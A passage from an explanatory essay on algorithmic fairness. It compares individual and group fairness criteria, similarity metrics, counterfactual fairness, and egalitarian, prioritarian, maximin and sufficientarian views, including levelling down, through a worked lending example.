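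- No rule that meets the Lipschitz condition can produce a selection gap larger than the earthmover distance between the groups.
- If no two people are more than 1 apart, some permitted rule produces a gap of exactly that size.

The first part follows from pairing each member of A with a member of B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. For the lender, 750 pairs have the same score and 250 pairs are 0.8 apart. Within each pair, the chances of approval differ by at most the distance, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance, which is 0.2. For the second part, Dwork and colleagues use a standard result about linear programs to show that the largest gap equals the smallest average distance.

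Individual fairness therefore guarantees near-parity only when the metric places the two groups close together. When they are far apart, the lender could still reach parity with a group-blind rule, but only if *a* = *c*, so that someone with a 10% chance of repaying is as likely to get a loan as someone with a 90% chance. The lender would lose money under every such rule except lending to nobody.

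Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short argument for why the conflict is general. If a classifier's predictions differ between groups, the smallest adjustment that achieves parity must depend on group membership, so two people with identical features and identical predictions can receive different outcomes. The argument applies only to the smallest adjustment, because a lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies both parity and individual fairness. However, a classifier that satisfies both usually isn't useful.

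### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues also see dangers in giving up parity. They imagine a population that is one-tenth minority, and an advertiser who shows good loan terms to people with high credit scores and worse terms to people with low ones. Nine tenths of the minority have low scores, compared with a tenth of the majority. A hostile advertiser could replace the worse offer with an insulting one and drive away nearly the whole minority while keeping most of its other customers. The Lipschitz condition would not prevent this, because everyone with a low score would see the same offer.

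For such cases they propose "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. It has two steps.

1. Match each member of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group, at random if necessary, so that the matches cover the other group evenly. Keep the total distance between matches as small as possible, and give similar members of the disadvantaged group similar matches.
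2. Find the best permitted rule for the other group alone, counting the gains and losses from both groups. Then treat each member of the disadvantaged group like their match.

For the lender, the first step gives these matches:

| Members of B scored | Matched to A's 0.9 | Matched to A's 0.5 | Matched to A's 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 33% | 47% |

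In the second step, the best rule for A is again to approve 40% of the people scored 0.9 and nobody else. In B, the chance of a loan is therefore 40% for people scored 0.9, 24% for those scored 0.5 and 8% for those scored 0.1. Each group gets 200 loans, and the lender's return is 16.

Safer borrowers in B keep a better chance of a loan than riskier ones, which prevents the lender from filling its quota with people it expects to default. Comparisons between the groups look odd, however, because someone in B with a score of 0.1 has an 8% chance of a loan, while someone in A with a score of 0.5 has none. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average size of such violations is at most the average distance between matches, which is about 0.21 here. That limit is as large as the earthmover distance that caused the problem, so it gives applicants in A little protection.

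They also suggest changing the metric itself. If unequal access to resources has left people's potential undeveloped, the strongest members of the disadvantaged group may be similar to the strongest members of the other group, even though their scores are lower. A metric that reflected this would place the groups closer together. Individual fairness would then produce parity without needing an exception, but the result would depend on who sets the metric and how.

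### Where the metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Lenders and colleges already use something like a metric when they rely on credit scores or on combinations of grades and test results. But a decision-maker can't be allowed to choose a metric to fit its decisions. According to the Duke slides, any classifier counts as fair under some metric. For example, a lender could define the distance between two people as the difference in how it treats them.

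Several researchers have tried to learn the metric from human judgments instead. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) assumes a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases, and shows how to approximate the arbiter's metric from a limited number of questions. For most questions, the arbiter judges which of two people is more similar to a third, which is easier than judging how similar two people are. The arbiter must also provide a few numerical distances and make no mistakes in the comparisons.

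*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. An expert might see three chest X-rays and say whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence for pneumonia. The model allows for mistakes, which are more likely when the second and third X-rays are at similar distances from the first. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, for example, the expert picks the nearer X-ray 73% of the time. The algorithm then finds the weights on the X-rays' features that best explain the answers. Olson and colleagues prove that its estimate approaches the true metric as the number of individuals and computing steps grows. The proof assumes that the answers reflect a true metric of a fairly simple form, and that experts depart from it only at random.

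Real answers fit that assumption less well. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked annotators to judge whether pairs of COMPAS defendants were similar, with race left off the profiles. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree, satisfying all of them can require much larger changes to scores. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One standard requires the first and second scores to be within 0.05 of each other, and the third and fourth as well. Another requires the same of the second and third, and of the fourth and fifth. Meeting either standard alone requires moving scores by at most 0.1, but meeting both requires moving some by 0.4, because the whole range must shrink from 1 to 0.2.

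Shah also shows how a designer can satisfy the similarity condition without changing any decisions. A model trained on the COMPAS data broke the similarity limits in 22% of cases. Moving every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5 removed all the observed violations but left every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged, so anyone the model had classed as high risk was still classed as high risk. This works only if the auditor applies the condition to scores. It would fail under the version used by Dwork and colleagues, who apply the condition to people's chances of each outcome.

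Whoever designs the metric must also decide which traits to include. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, observe that no US statute or regulation has yet put individual fairness into practice. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants. The defendants in each pair had very similar criminal histories, but one was labelled low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants were asked whether the difference in labels was fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

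| Participants saw | Ratings of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Also race | 55.9% |
| Also sex | 54.2% |
| Also age | 58.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from legal arguments and participants' written comments, that the metric should take account of age and sex and ignore race. The ratings themselves give this conclusion little support. In more than half the ratings, participants also accepted opposite labels for defendants who were highly similar by the researchers' metric, which suggests that many participants did not share that metric.

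Past decisions are another source of data. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tested several learning methods on people's judgments of recidivism predictions and suggests that using existing judgments about single cases may be easier than collecting new comparisons. But if those past judgments were unfair, a metric learned from them will be too.

### Merit ordering and counterfactual fairness

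Some criteria compare individuals without a similarity metric. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes one from Joseph and colleagues, under which a decision-maker should never favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. The lender's single cut-off meets this criterion, because a safer applicant never has a worse chance than a riskier one, but the fair affirmative action policy does not. The criterion permits sharp cut-offs because it doesn't limit how much a small difference in merit can matter. Fleisher objects that existing oppression affects who has merit, so the criterion can reproduce the injustice it was meant to prevent.

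According to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one had their protected trait been different. Checking this requires a causal model of how the trait affects the rest of the person's file. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a simpler version that switches the trait and leaves the rest of the file alone. The lender automatically passes the simpler version because it never looks at an applicant's group, but it might fail the causal version. Suppose an applicant in B has a score of 0.5 because of where they grew up. If they had belonged to A, they would have grown up somewhere else and scored 0.9. The lender refuses this applicant but would have approved them as a member of A.

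Counterfactual fairness captures the complaint of people whose group has made it harder for them to show that they will repay. But it needs evidence that no lender has, since nobody can observe how an applicant's life would have gone in a different group. Two analysts with different causal models could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. Those who doubt that race can be separated from the rest of a person's life will also doubt that there is an answer to how that life would have gone if the person's race were different.

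### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't define fairness and that designers shouldn't rely on it alone. The simplest reason is that similar treatment can still be bad. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants alike, and so does a court system that raises every defendant's risk score by the same large amount for no reason. Dwork and colleagues knew that treating everyone identically always satisfies their condition, and they rely on the decision-maker's own interests to rule out useless solutions. That works for a college that wants students, but less well for the lender, because the most profitable rule that satisfies the condition refuses most of the lender's safest applicants.

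Another objection is that the arbiters may be biased. Combining many arbiters' judgments cancels out random mistakes but preserves a bias that most of them share. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, but this doesn't rule out biases the arbiter is unaware of. Fleisher recommends checking a learned metric against group measures, which can reveal a pattern that no single comparison shows.

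Fleisher also argues that the metric depends on earlier moral judgments, and illustrates this with two universities. One trains its program on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the program predicts success well because racism on campus holds Black students back. The other uses affirmative action, and treats a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can write a metric under which its program is individually fair. Only a judgment about which uses of race are acceptable distinguishes the two cases, and the Lipschitz condition does not supply that judgment. Dwork and colleagues never claimed that it would, and describe the metric as society's best current approximation, open to debate. The objection therefore shows that individual fairness fails as a definition of fairness, but it can still be useful for making a decision-maker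 state its judgments and apply them consistently, a role Fleisher partly accepts.

The last objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points. The committee clearly prefers the new Claire to the old one, but still can't choose between her and Bridget. Fleisher takes this to mean that Bridget is almost no distance from either version of Claire. But the two versions of Claire are a noticeable distance apart, which breaks the rule that the distance between two points can't be greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

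This argument is weaker than the others, because two people can be hard to choose between without being similar. Bridget and Claire may be hard to compare because they are so different. A metric could place them far apart and the two versions of Claire close together without contradiction. The condition would then place almost no limit on how differently the committee treats Bridget and Claire, which seems right for a hard choice but doesn't help the committee choose.

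### Two assumptions about the data

The dispute over metrics suggests that the conflict between individual and group fairness may really be about how well the data reflect people's qualities. Binns draws on a distinction by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian between the qualities a decision-maker cares about and the data it has. An admissions office may want students with self-control, for example, but have only their answers to a survey. It could assume that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data reflect people's real qualities accurately. Or it could assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have the same underlying qualities and any difference in the data comes from bias in society.

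Binns argues that either assumption can lead to an individual measure or a group measure:

| Assumed cause of group differences | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's scores on an admissions test by an average of 100 points. It could require equal admission rates for both groups, or it could keep individual fairness and treat an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. If the college instead thinks the gap arises because members of the other group study harder, it could leave the scores unadjusted, or require only that predictions be equally well calibrated for both groups.

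On this view, people who contrast individual fairness with group fairness are usually comparing an unadjusted metric with statistical parity, which are in opposite corners of the table. The same moral conflict can arise between two group measures, as it did in the COMPAS dispute. A rejected applicant with 1550 points who complains that someone with 1500 got in is disputing the assumption about hardship.

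### Whether adjusting the metric settles the dispute

Binns is right that neither kind of measure belongs to one moral outlook. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and not from choice, could use either. But the two measures in a row of the table are not interchangeable, so a lender that has chosen an assumption must still choose whom to protect. If the lender blames unjust structures, it can satisfy statistical parity by approving any 500 people in B, including the riskiest. Under an adjusted metric, it could not prefer them to safer applicants who count as similar to the people it approves in A. In the top row, the lender can score good borrowers in B at their group's average under calibration, but under an unadjusted metric it would have to treat them like equally safe people in A.

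"Unjust structures" also covers different kinds of cause. In Binns's lending example, a bank's records show women repaying less often than men, partly because clerks gave men more time to pay and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. Adjusting for the clerks' leniency toward men corrects a mistake in the records, and the bank can test the correction by giving everyone the same deadlines. Unpredictable expenses do make a missed payment more likely, so adjusting for them would not make the bank's predictions more accurate. The bank may still owe these women a loan, but the reason would have to be fairness or need.

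The invented lender can appeal only to the second kind of reason, since its scores are true chances of repaying. It could decide that a borrower in B with a score of 0.5 is similar to a borrower in A with a score of 0.9. Individual fairness would then require it to treat them alike, even though half the borrowers with a score of 0.5 would still default.

Mixed causes are harder still. Suppose the college thinks hardship explains somewhere between 50 and 100 of the missing points. An applicant from the disadvantaged group has 1500, and an applicant from the other group has 1570. The first applicant is ahead if the adjustment is 100, but behind if it is 50. The metric has the advantage over strict parity that it can express any figure between the extremes, but it doesn't determine which figure is correct. An average adjustment is also wrong for some of the individuals whom individual fairness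 was supposed to protect. A rich applicant from the disadvantaged group gains 100 points for hardship they may never have faced, while a poor applicant from the other group gains nothing.

Even when nobody knows the causes, someone must choose how much to adjust the scores, and leaving them alone amounts to choosing an adjustment of zero. Binns accepts that these assumptions are hard to establish and open to challenge, and that a decision-maker might reasonably decide not to use a machine-learning system at all. Including the adjustment in the metric makes the dispute visible and lets an applicant challenge a specific figure, although people who disagreed about the causes will also disagree about the figure.

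### Judging a person as an individual

Some people who prefer individual fairness may want the stronger requirement that a decision-maker judge each person on their own circumstances, not by generalizing from others. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls this "particularised" justice. Binns traces it to Aristotle, who held that some matters of human behaviour can't be settled rightly in general terms. Aristotle also held that like cases deserve like treatment.

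No statistical rule can meet this demand, including individual fairness. The lender treats all 500 people with a score of 0.5 alike because similar people in the past repaid about half the time. A finer metric would use more facts about each person, but it would still group them with others who share those facts. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a special case of group fairness with very small groups.

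Unlike the rule, a human reviewer can consider a fact nobody thought to record, such as a recent illness that explains a missed payment. This is a good argument for letting people appeal. The reviewer still has to generalize, though, since the illness matters only because people who recover usually start paying again. Decisions may also become inconsistent again, because another reviewer might not ask about illness.

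### Methods that combine both kinds of measure

Designers who want some protection of each kind can build both into a classifier. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed research that does this explicitly. Most of the methods work during training, and a typical one minimizes

prediction error + λ<sub>1</sub> × group unfairness + λ<sub>2</sub> × individual unfairness,

where the designer chooses the weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>. Group unfairness might be the gap in selection rates, and individual unfairness the differences in predictions between similar people. Other methods change the data first. Zemel and colleagues, for example, replace each person with a typical profile, chosen so that similar people tend to get the same profile and each profile is equally common in every group.

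These methods can find compromises that a designer would otherwise miss, and sometimes they improve both kinds of fairness. This can happen when the starting model treats similar people inconsistently, because removing the inconsistency may also narrow the gap between groups. The invented lender cannot improve both under a group-blind rule, because narrowing its selection gap always means treating its safest and riskiest applicants more alike.

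The evidence is also narrow, because most methods have been tested on the same few datasets, chiefly US census incomes, COMPAS and German credit records. Only 56% of the works reviewed have public code. Nearly all the methods require data on everyone's protected traits during training, which lenders and employers often don't have. Benítez-Peña and colleagues also found little guidance on how to set the weights or match them to legal and social requirements. A lender using one of these methods would still have to decide how large a gap between groups it would accept to avoid treating two similar applicants differently.

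## Deciding whether to prevent discrimination or improve outcomes for the worst-off

A lender that wants to be fair could try to avoid basing any decision on an applicant's group, to close any gap between groups that it can't justify, or to improve outcomes for the people who have least, whichever group they belong to. The single cut-off achieves the first and narrowest aim, because the lender never looks at group membership. It achieves the second only if different repayment rates justify approving 50% of group A and 25% of group B, and people will disagree about whether they do. The cut-off does nothing for the 750 applicants with a score of 0.1, a third of whom are in A.

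### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society in which warriors get the best food, housing and pay, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) supposes that a program picks the winners on fighting ability alone. Warriors' children have a large advantage because they grow up better fed and trained. This society has formal equality of opportunity, since everyone can compete and only relevant abilities count. It lacks substantive equality of opportunity, which also requires a fair chance to acquire those abilities.

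Hoda Heidari and colleagues apply these ideas to classifiers in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. Formal equality of opportunity amounts to removing the protected trait from the data. A hiring program that ignores sex satisfies it, even if prejudice has kept women from getting the degrees the program selects for. An even more permissive libertarian version lets a firm use any information it holds legitimately, including race or sex.

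For the substantive version they borrow a model from economics, in which a person's benefit depends on their circumstances, their effort and the policy in force. "Effort" here covers everything for which people may be held accountable, which can include talent. In a version based on the work of John Rawls, people with equal effort must have the same prospects whatever their circumstances:

F(*u* | *c*, *e*) = F(*u* | *c*′, *e*),

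where F is the distribution of the benefit *u* among people with circumstances *c* and effort *e*.

Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that come from luck, can go further than the Rawlsian version. The economist John Roemer points out that circumstances also affect how much effort people make, so he ranks each person's effort within their own group. Suppose Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian version, Alice and Bob have the same job prospects because their education is equal. Under Roemer's version, Alice has the same prospects as Ben because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice.

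Heidari and colleagues then take the difference between what each person gets and what that person has a claim to. Each criterion in the table requires that, among people with equal claims, this difference have the same distribution in every group.

| Criterion | Assumed claim | Assumed benefit | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | the same for everyone | the decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | the true outcome | the decision | Rawlsian |
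| Equal accuracy | the same for everyone | the size of the error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity, for approvals and refusals | the prediction | the true outcome | luck egalitarian |

The table makes some doubtful assumptions easy to see. Equal accuracy, for example, treats an employee who earns more than they deserve the same as one who earns less than they deserve. Predictive parity assumes that people should be held accountable for their predicted risk rather than for what they go on to do. Heidari and colleagues think this is sometimes right, such as when the law punishes equally dangerous drunk drivers alike even though only some of them crash.

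But predictive parity fits Roemer's idea poorly. The mapping gives all approved applicants the same rank, although the lender approves the top half of A and only the top quarter of B. Someone at the 60th percentile of their group would therefore get a loan in A but not in B. If the lender measured effort by score and compared applicants by their rank within their group, it would have to approve the same share of each group, as statistical parity requires, starting with the safest applicants.

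Luck egalitarianism also faces a dilemma, described by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and discussed in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022). Withholding help from disadvantaged people blames them for their misfortune, but helping them on the grounds that they are inferior expresses contempt. A lender that lowered its approval threshold for group B would need to explain why without implying that B's members are inferior.

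### Reasons to stop at preventing discrimination

Robert Nozick held that most goods already belong to someone, so asking how best to distribute them is a mistake. Others think that justice means giving people what they deserve, which depends on what they have done. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) sets both objections aside by considering only cases where nobody has a special claim. The lender can't set them aside so easily, because its money already belongs to someone and its applicants have records of what they have done.

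The argument from desert is weaker than the one from ownership. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, whose work Jain and colleagues build on, argues that effort and opportunity interact repeatedly to shape a person. The lender's scores can't separate the two, so a score of 0.9 shows that someone will probably repay, but not how much of that is due to their own effort.

A lender that favours group B must also justify its decisions to the applicants it refuses in group A who are as likely to repay as those it accepts in B. Some of them grew up just as poor. Their complaint is a reason against using group membership to decide who gets help, but not against helping the poorest applicants in both groups.

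Even people who object to inequality may doubt that correcting it is the lender's job. Parfit distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, from deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing. On the deontic view, a lender that did not cause the difference between A and B, and that treats equally safe applicants alike, may have done nothing unjust, though whoever did cause the difference may have acted unjustly.

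Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016 shows how hard it is to separate preventing discrimination from improving outcomes for the worst-off. The company said it had considered only efficiency and cost, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, calls the cost-minimizing approach unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities. Yet he thinks democratic politics should decide how much of that inequality Amazon must remedy, and that no definition of fairness can settle the question.

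Rawls's theory offers a more specific reason for restraint. Under the difference principle, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant this principle for the "basic structure" of society, its main political, economic and social institutions taken as a system. He did not assume that the same principles would suit private associations. Schools, taxes and property law together determine how the worst-off live, while a single lender has little influence. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the algorithm a role like that of social institutions in traditional theories of justice. Someone who accepts Rawls's restriction would not give a single lender's algorithm that role.

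The objection is strong for one small lender among many, but much weaker for a court, which is part of the basic structure, or for a credit score that nearly every lender uses. A government can also apply the difference principle when it writes the rules for lenders, even if no lender has to apply it on its own. Rawls also gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so his theory rules out raising the incomes of the worst-off by shutting one group out of good positions.

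### Reasons to go further

A classifier can treat everyone by the same standard and still perpetuate an earlier injustice. Green imagines a risk score that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute. But it would label a larger share of Black defendants high-risk, because past and present discrimination has left more Black people in conditions that lead to crime. Courts that used this score to detain people would add to the harm done by that discrimination. Better prediction could not close the invented lender's gap either, because the groups' base rates differ.

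The harm can also spread from one kind of decision to another. Some employers have used credit scores to choose whom to hire, so a person with a low score may be refused a job as well as a loan, and then find it harder to repay any debts. Benjamin Eidelson calls the result "patterned inequality", in which decisions based on people's likely success keep rewarding those who already do well. Algorithms are likely to strengthen such patterns because they are good at finding them.

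Checking one decision-maker at a time can miss how much a refusal harms someone, because the harm depends on whether others refuse them too. Suppose three lenders each refuse 44% of the people in B who would repay, as the invented lender does. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, all three refuse about 8% of these people. If they use the same score and cut-off, all three refuse 44%. Each lender's error rates are the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would show no difference. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call shutting people out repeatedly in this way "systemic exclusion".

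Jain and colleagues draw on Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities, and when those who fail to pass are shut out completely rather than just disadvantaged. Even if the warrior society trained every child equally from birth, a child with a talent for writing and none for fighting would have a complaint. More routes to a good life would help that child more than a fairer contest would. Borrowers might similarly benefit from having lenders that look at different evidence.

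Green's proposal, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness measures are appropriate. Otherwise, reformers look for ways to reduce the differences before the decision or the harm after it. Last, they ask whether an algorithm could help.

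In pretrial decisions, this could mean improving access to education and housing, which reduces crime, or supporting high-risk defendants instead of jailing them. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. A lender can't equalize schooling, but it might make a refusal less damaging by offering a smaller first loan.

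These reforms address causes that changing the cut-off cannot affect. They also avoid the worst of the conflict between criteria, since equal base rates would remove it and milder consequences would make it matter less. But they take time and usually need government action, and the lender has 2,000 applications to decide now, so it still needs to decide whose interests should come first.

### Maximin, priority and sufficiency

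Under maximin, the best option is the one in which the worst-off do best. Rawls's difference principle applies this idea to the basic structure of society. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small one to someone worse off.

Parfit introduces the issue with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, but he doesn't think this urgency is necessarily decisive.

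Sufficientarians judge a distribution by whether people have enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, retell an example from Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while shares of five would save eight people. Once everyone has enough, a sufficientarian sees no moral value in equality itself.

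To see how much these views can differ, suppose four policies would leave two groups of equal size at the following levels of well-being. As in Parfit's examples, nobody deserves more than anyone else, and each unit of well-being is an equal benefit to whoever receives it.

| Policy | Each person in group 1 | Each person in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 25 | 25 |
| X | 64 | 49 |
| Y | 121 | 36 |
| Z | 144 | 16 |

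| View | Ranking, best first | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | W, X, Y, Z | the smallest gap |
| Utilitarian | Z, Y, X, W | the largest total |
| Maximin | X, Y, W, Z | the highest level for the worst-off |
| Prioritarian | Y, Z, X, W | the largest total after giving extra weight to the worse-off |
| Sufficientarian | X and Y tied, then Z, then W | the most people with at least 30 |

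The prioritarian ranking here adds up the square roots of people's levels, so raising someone from 16 to 25 counts as much as raising someone from 121 to 144. Other functions are possible, and one that gives enough extra weight to the worse-off produces the same ranking as maximin. The sufficientarian ranking depends just as heavily on where the threshold for "enough" is set. A luck egalitarian would rank the policies as a strict egalitarian does if the gaps came from luck, but would not object to gaps that came from people's choices.

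Most egalitarians are pluralists, who care about both equality and how well off people are, and they have difficulty balancing the two. Parfit compares a world where everyone's well-being is at 150 with one where half the people are at 200 and half are at some lower number. When that number is anywhere from about 120 to 150, pluralists may find it hard to say which world is better, and they have no principle for deciding.

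The other views have problems too. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that prioritarianism can favour small benefits for people who are already well off. Maximin ranks Y above Z because group 2 does better, and would do so even if group 2 gained only one unit and group 1 lost an enormous amount. Sufficientarians may give no weight to a large gain for someone who remains just below the threshold.

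### Levelling down

The lender could achieve statistical parity by approving 250 of the 500 people in A with a score of 0.9, along with the 250 people in B it already approves.

| Policy | Approved, A / B | Approved and repay, A / B | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 500 / 250 | 450 / 225 | 450 |
| Parity at 25% | 250 / 250 | 225 / 225 | 300 |
| Equal opportunity | 500 / 400 | 450 / 300 | 300 |

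Either change costs the lender 150. Under parity at 25%, the lender loses this money by turning away 250 people in A, 225 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in B gains a loan. Under equal opportunity, 150 more people in B get loans.

Philosophers call the first policy levelling down, because it achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Parfit uses such cases against telic egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself. That view implies that a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off, which most people find hard to accept.

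A strict egalitarian about selection rates would prefer parity at 25% to equal opportunity. Maximin and prioritarianism favour equal opportunity if the 150 extra loans are good for the people who get them. But half of these borrowers will default, so the extra loans do more harm than good if a default hurts a borrower more than a repaid loan helps one.

Levelling down is also often the most profitable way to satisfy a criterion. The lender makes 300 with parity at 25%, but only 200 with parity at 50%. It could also satisfy equal opportunity by levelling down. If it approved only 375 people in A and left approvals in B unchanged, it would make 375 instead of 300.

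Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often make two groups' rates match by raising one and lowering the other. A group criterion requires the rates to match but doesn't set their level, and designers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to the decisions the model is least sure of, in both groups. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because researchers who measure only the gap end up acting as if nothing else mattered.

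Their main example is a cancer-screening program that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The designers can first reclassify as high-risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain. This leads to more unnecessary scans but fewer missed cancers, which is usually worthwhile. If a gap remains when going further would reduce accuracy too much, they could close it by moving some white patients from high-risk to low-risk. The program would then miss more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

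To see whether this happens in practice, they ran standard examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The methods narrowed the gaps by improving one group's rates and worsening the other's. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate in every group. Reporting only the size of the gap would hide these losses.

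The computer-vision result is the clearest evidence of pure levelling down. In the toolkit examples one group gained, so the other group's loss was levelling down only if the first group could have gained without it. That may be impossible when places are limited. If the lender had only 750 loans to give, it could approve more people in B only by refusing some in A. The medical example is so persuasive because there is no such limit on correct cancer predictions.

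Pluralist egalitarians reply that levelling down can be better in one respect and still worse overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a moral theory must also be right about which facts make an outcome better, so it matters whether levelling down improves anything. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. The objection draws much of its force from the idea that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Egalitarians can reject that idea because it also conflicts with other values. For example, many people think it is in one way bad for a murderer to live in luxury, even if stopping it would benefit no one. Temkin (2003) also argues in *Equality, priority or what?* that prioritarianism is no substitute for egalitarianism.

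The lender does not need to settle this debate. Even if parity at 25% is better in one respect, a pluralist can reject it when the same money would pay for 150 more loans in B.

A more practical defence of levelling down is that it can lead to something better later. When a lawsuit tried to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the validity of the state's marriage law was resolved, hoping to hasten equal marriage. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, responded to a desegregation order by closing its public swimming pools to everyone, to keep Black and white residents apart.

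Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can serve such a purpose, or remove an advantage that one group should never have had. A developer might even make a model worse for the favoured group so that a company could not release it until it worked for everyone. But when software lowers a group's rate only because that is the easiest way to close a gap, the change serves no such purpose. Their charge is therefore more convincing as a criticism of common practice than as a claim about what fairness researchers believe. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates.

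### Whether the worst-off are persons or groups

Rawls described the worst-off through a representative person from the least advantaged social class. Most later theories of justice are about individuals, while most fairness criteria compare groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi connect the two through an approach they call "approximate justice". No real system distributes benefits perfectly, so one can ask how far people are from what they should get, and also whether the shortfalls are concentrated in particular groups. In their view, group criteria measure only the second.

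Two of their examples show why both questions matter. Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to each member of one small group. The grades are nearly equal across the class, yet only that group gets lower grades than it deserves. Now suppose a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin. No group does worse than another, but many people who would repay are refused loans.

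Suppose the ideal is that the invented lender gives a loan to everyone who would repay. The single cut-off denies loans to 325 of these people: 150 of the 600 in A (25%) and 175 of the 400 in B (44%). The total measures how far the lender is from the ideal, while equal opportunity measures the gap between the two percentages. Approving only 375 people in A would close the gap but raise the total to about 438.

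Applying a theory of justice directly to group averages can produce absurd results. Suppose a person needs 10 units of food to live. In one group, 95% of people have 10.5 units and 5% have none, so the average is just under 10. In another, 95% have 9 units and 5% have 50, so the average is about 11. A rule that every group's average must reach 10 would pass the second group, where 95% of people have too little food to live, and fail the first. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi would instead compare the share of each group that has enough.

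Maximin has the same difficulty. If the lender treats B as the worst-off group and tries to raise its average, it may ignore the 250 people in A with a score of 0.1. Looking only at individuals, however, can hide unequal opportunities between groups. Suppose six people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour, and three of them belong to a marginalized group. The worst-off person earns 10 euros however these wages are assigned, so every assignment is equally good under maximin. But if the three marginalized workers have the three lowest wages and are as talented and motivated as the rest, they have probably had worse opportunities. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi suggest comparing how often members of each group fall into the worst-off 5%, or how well the worst-off 5% of each group do.

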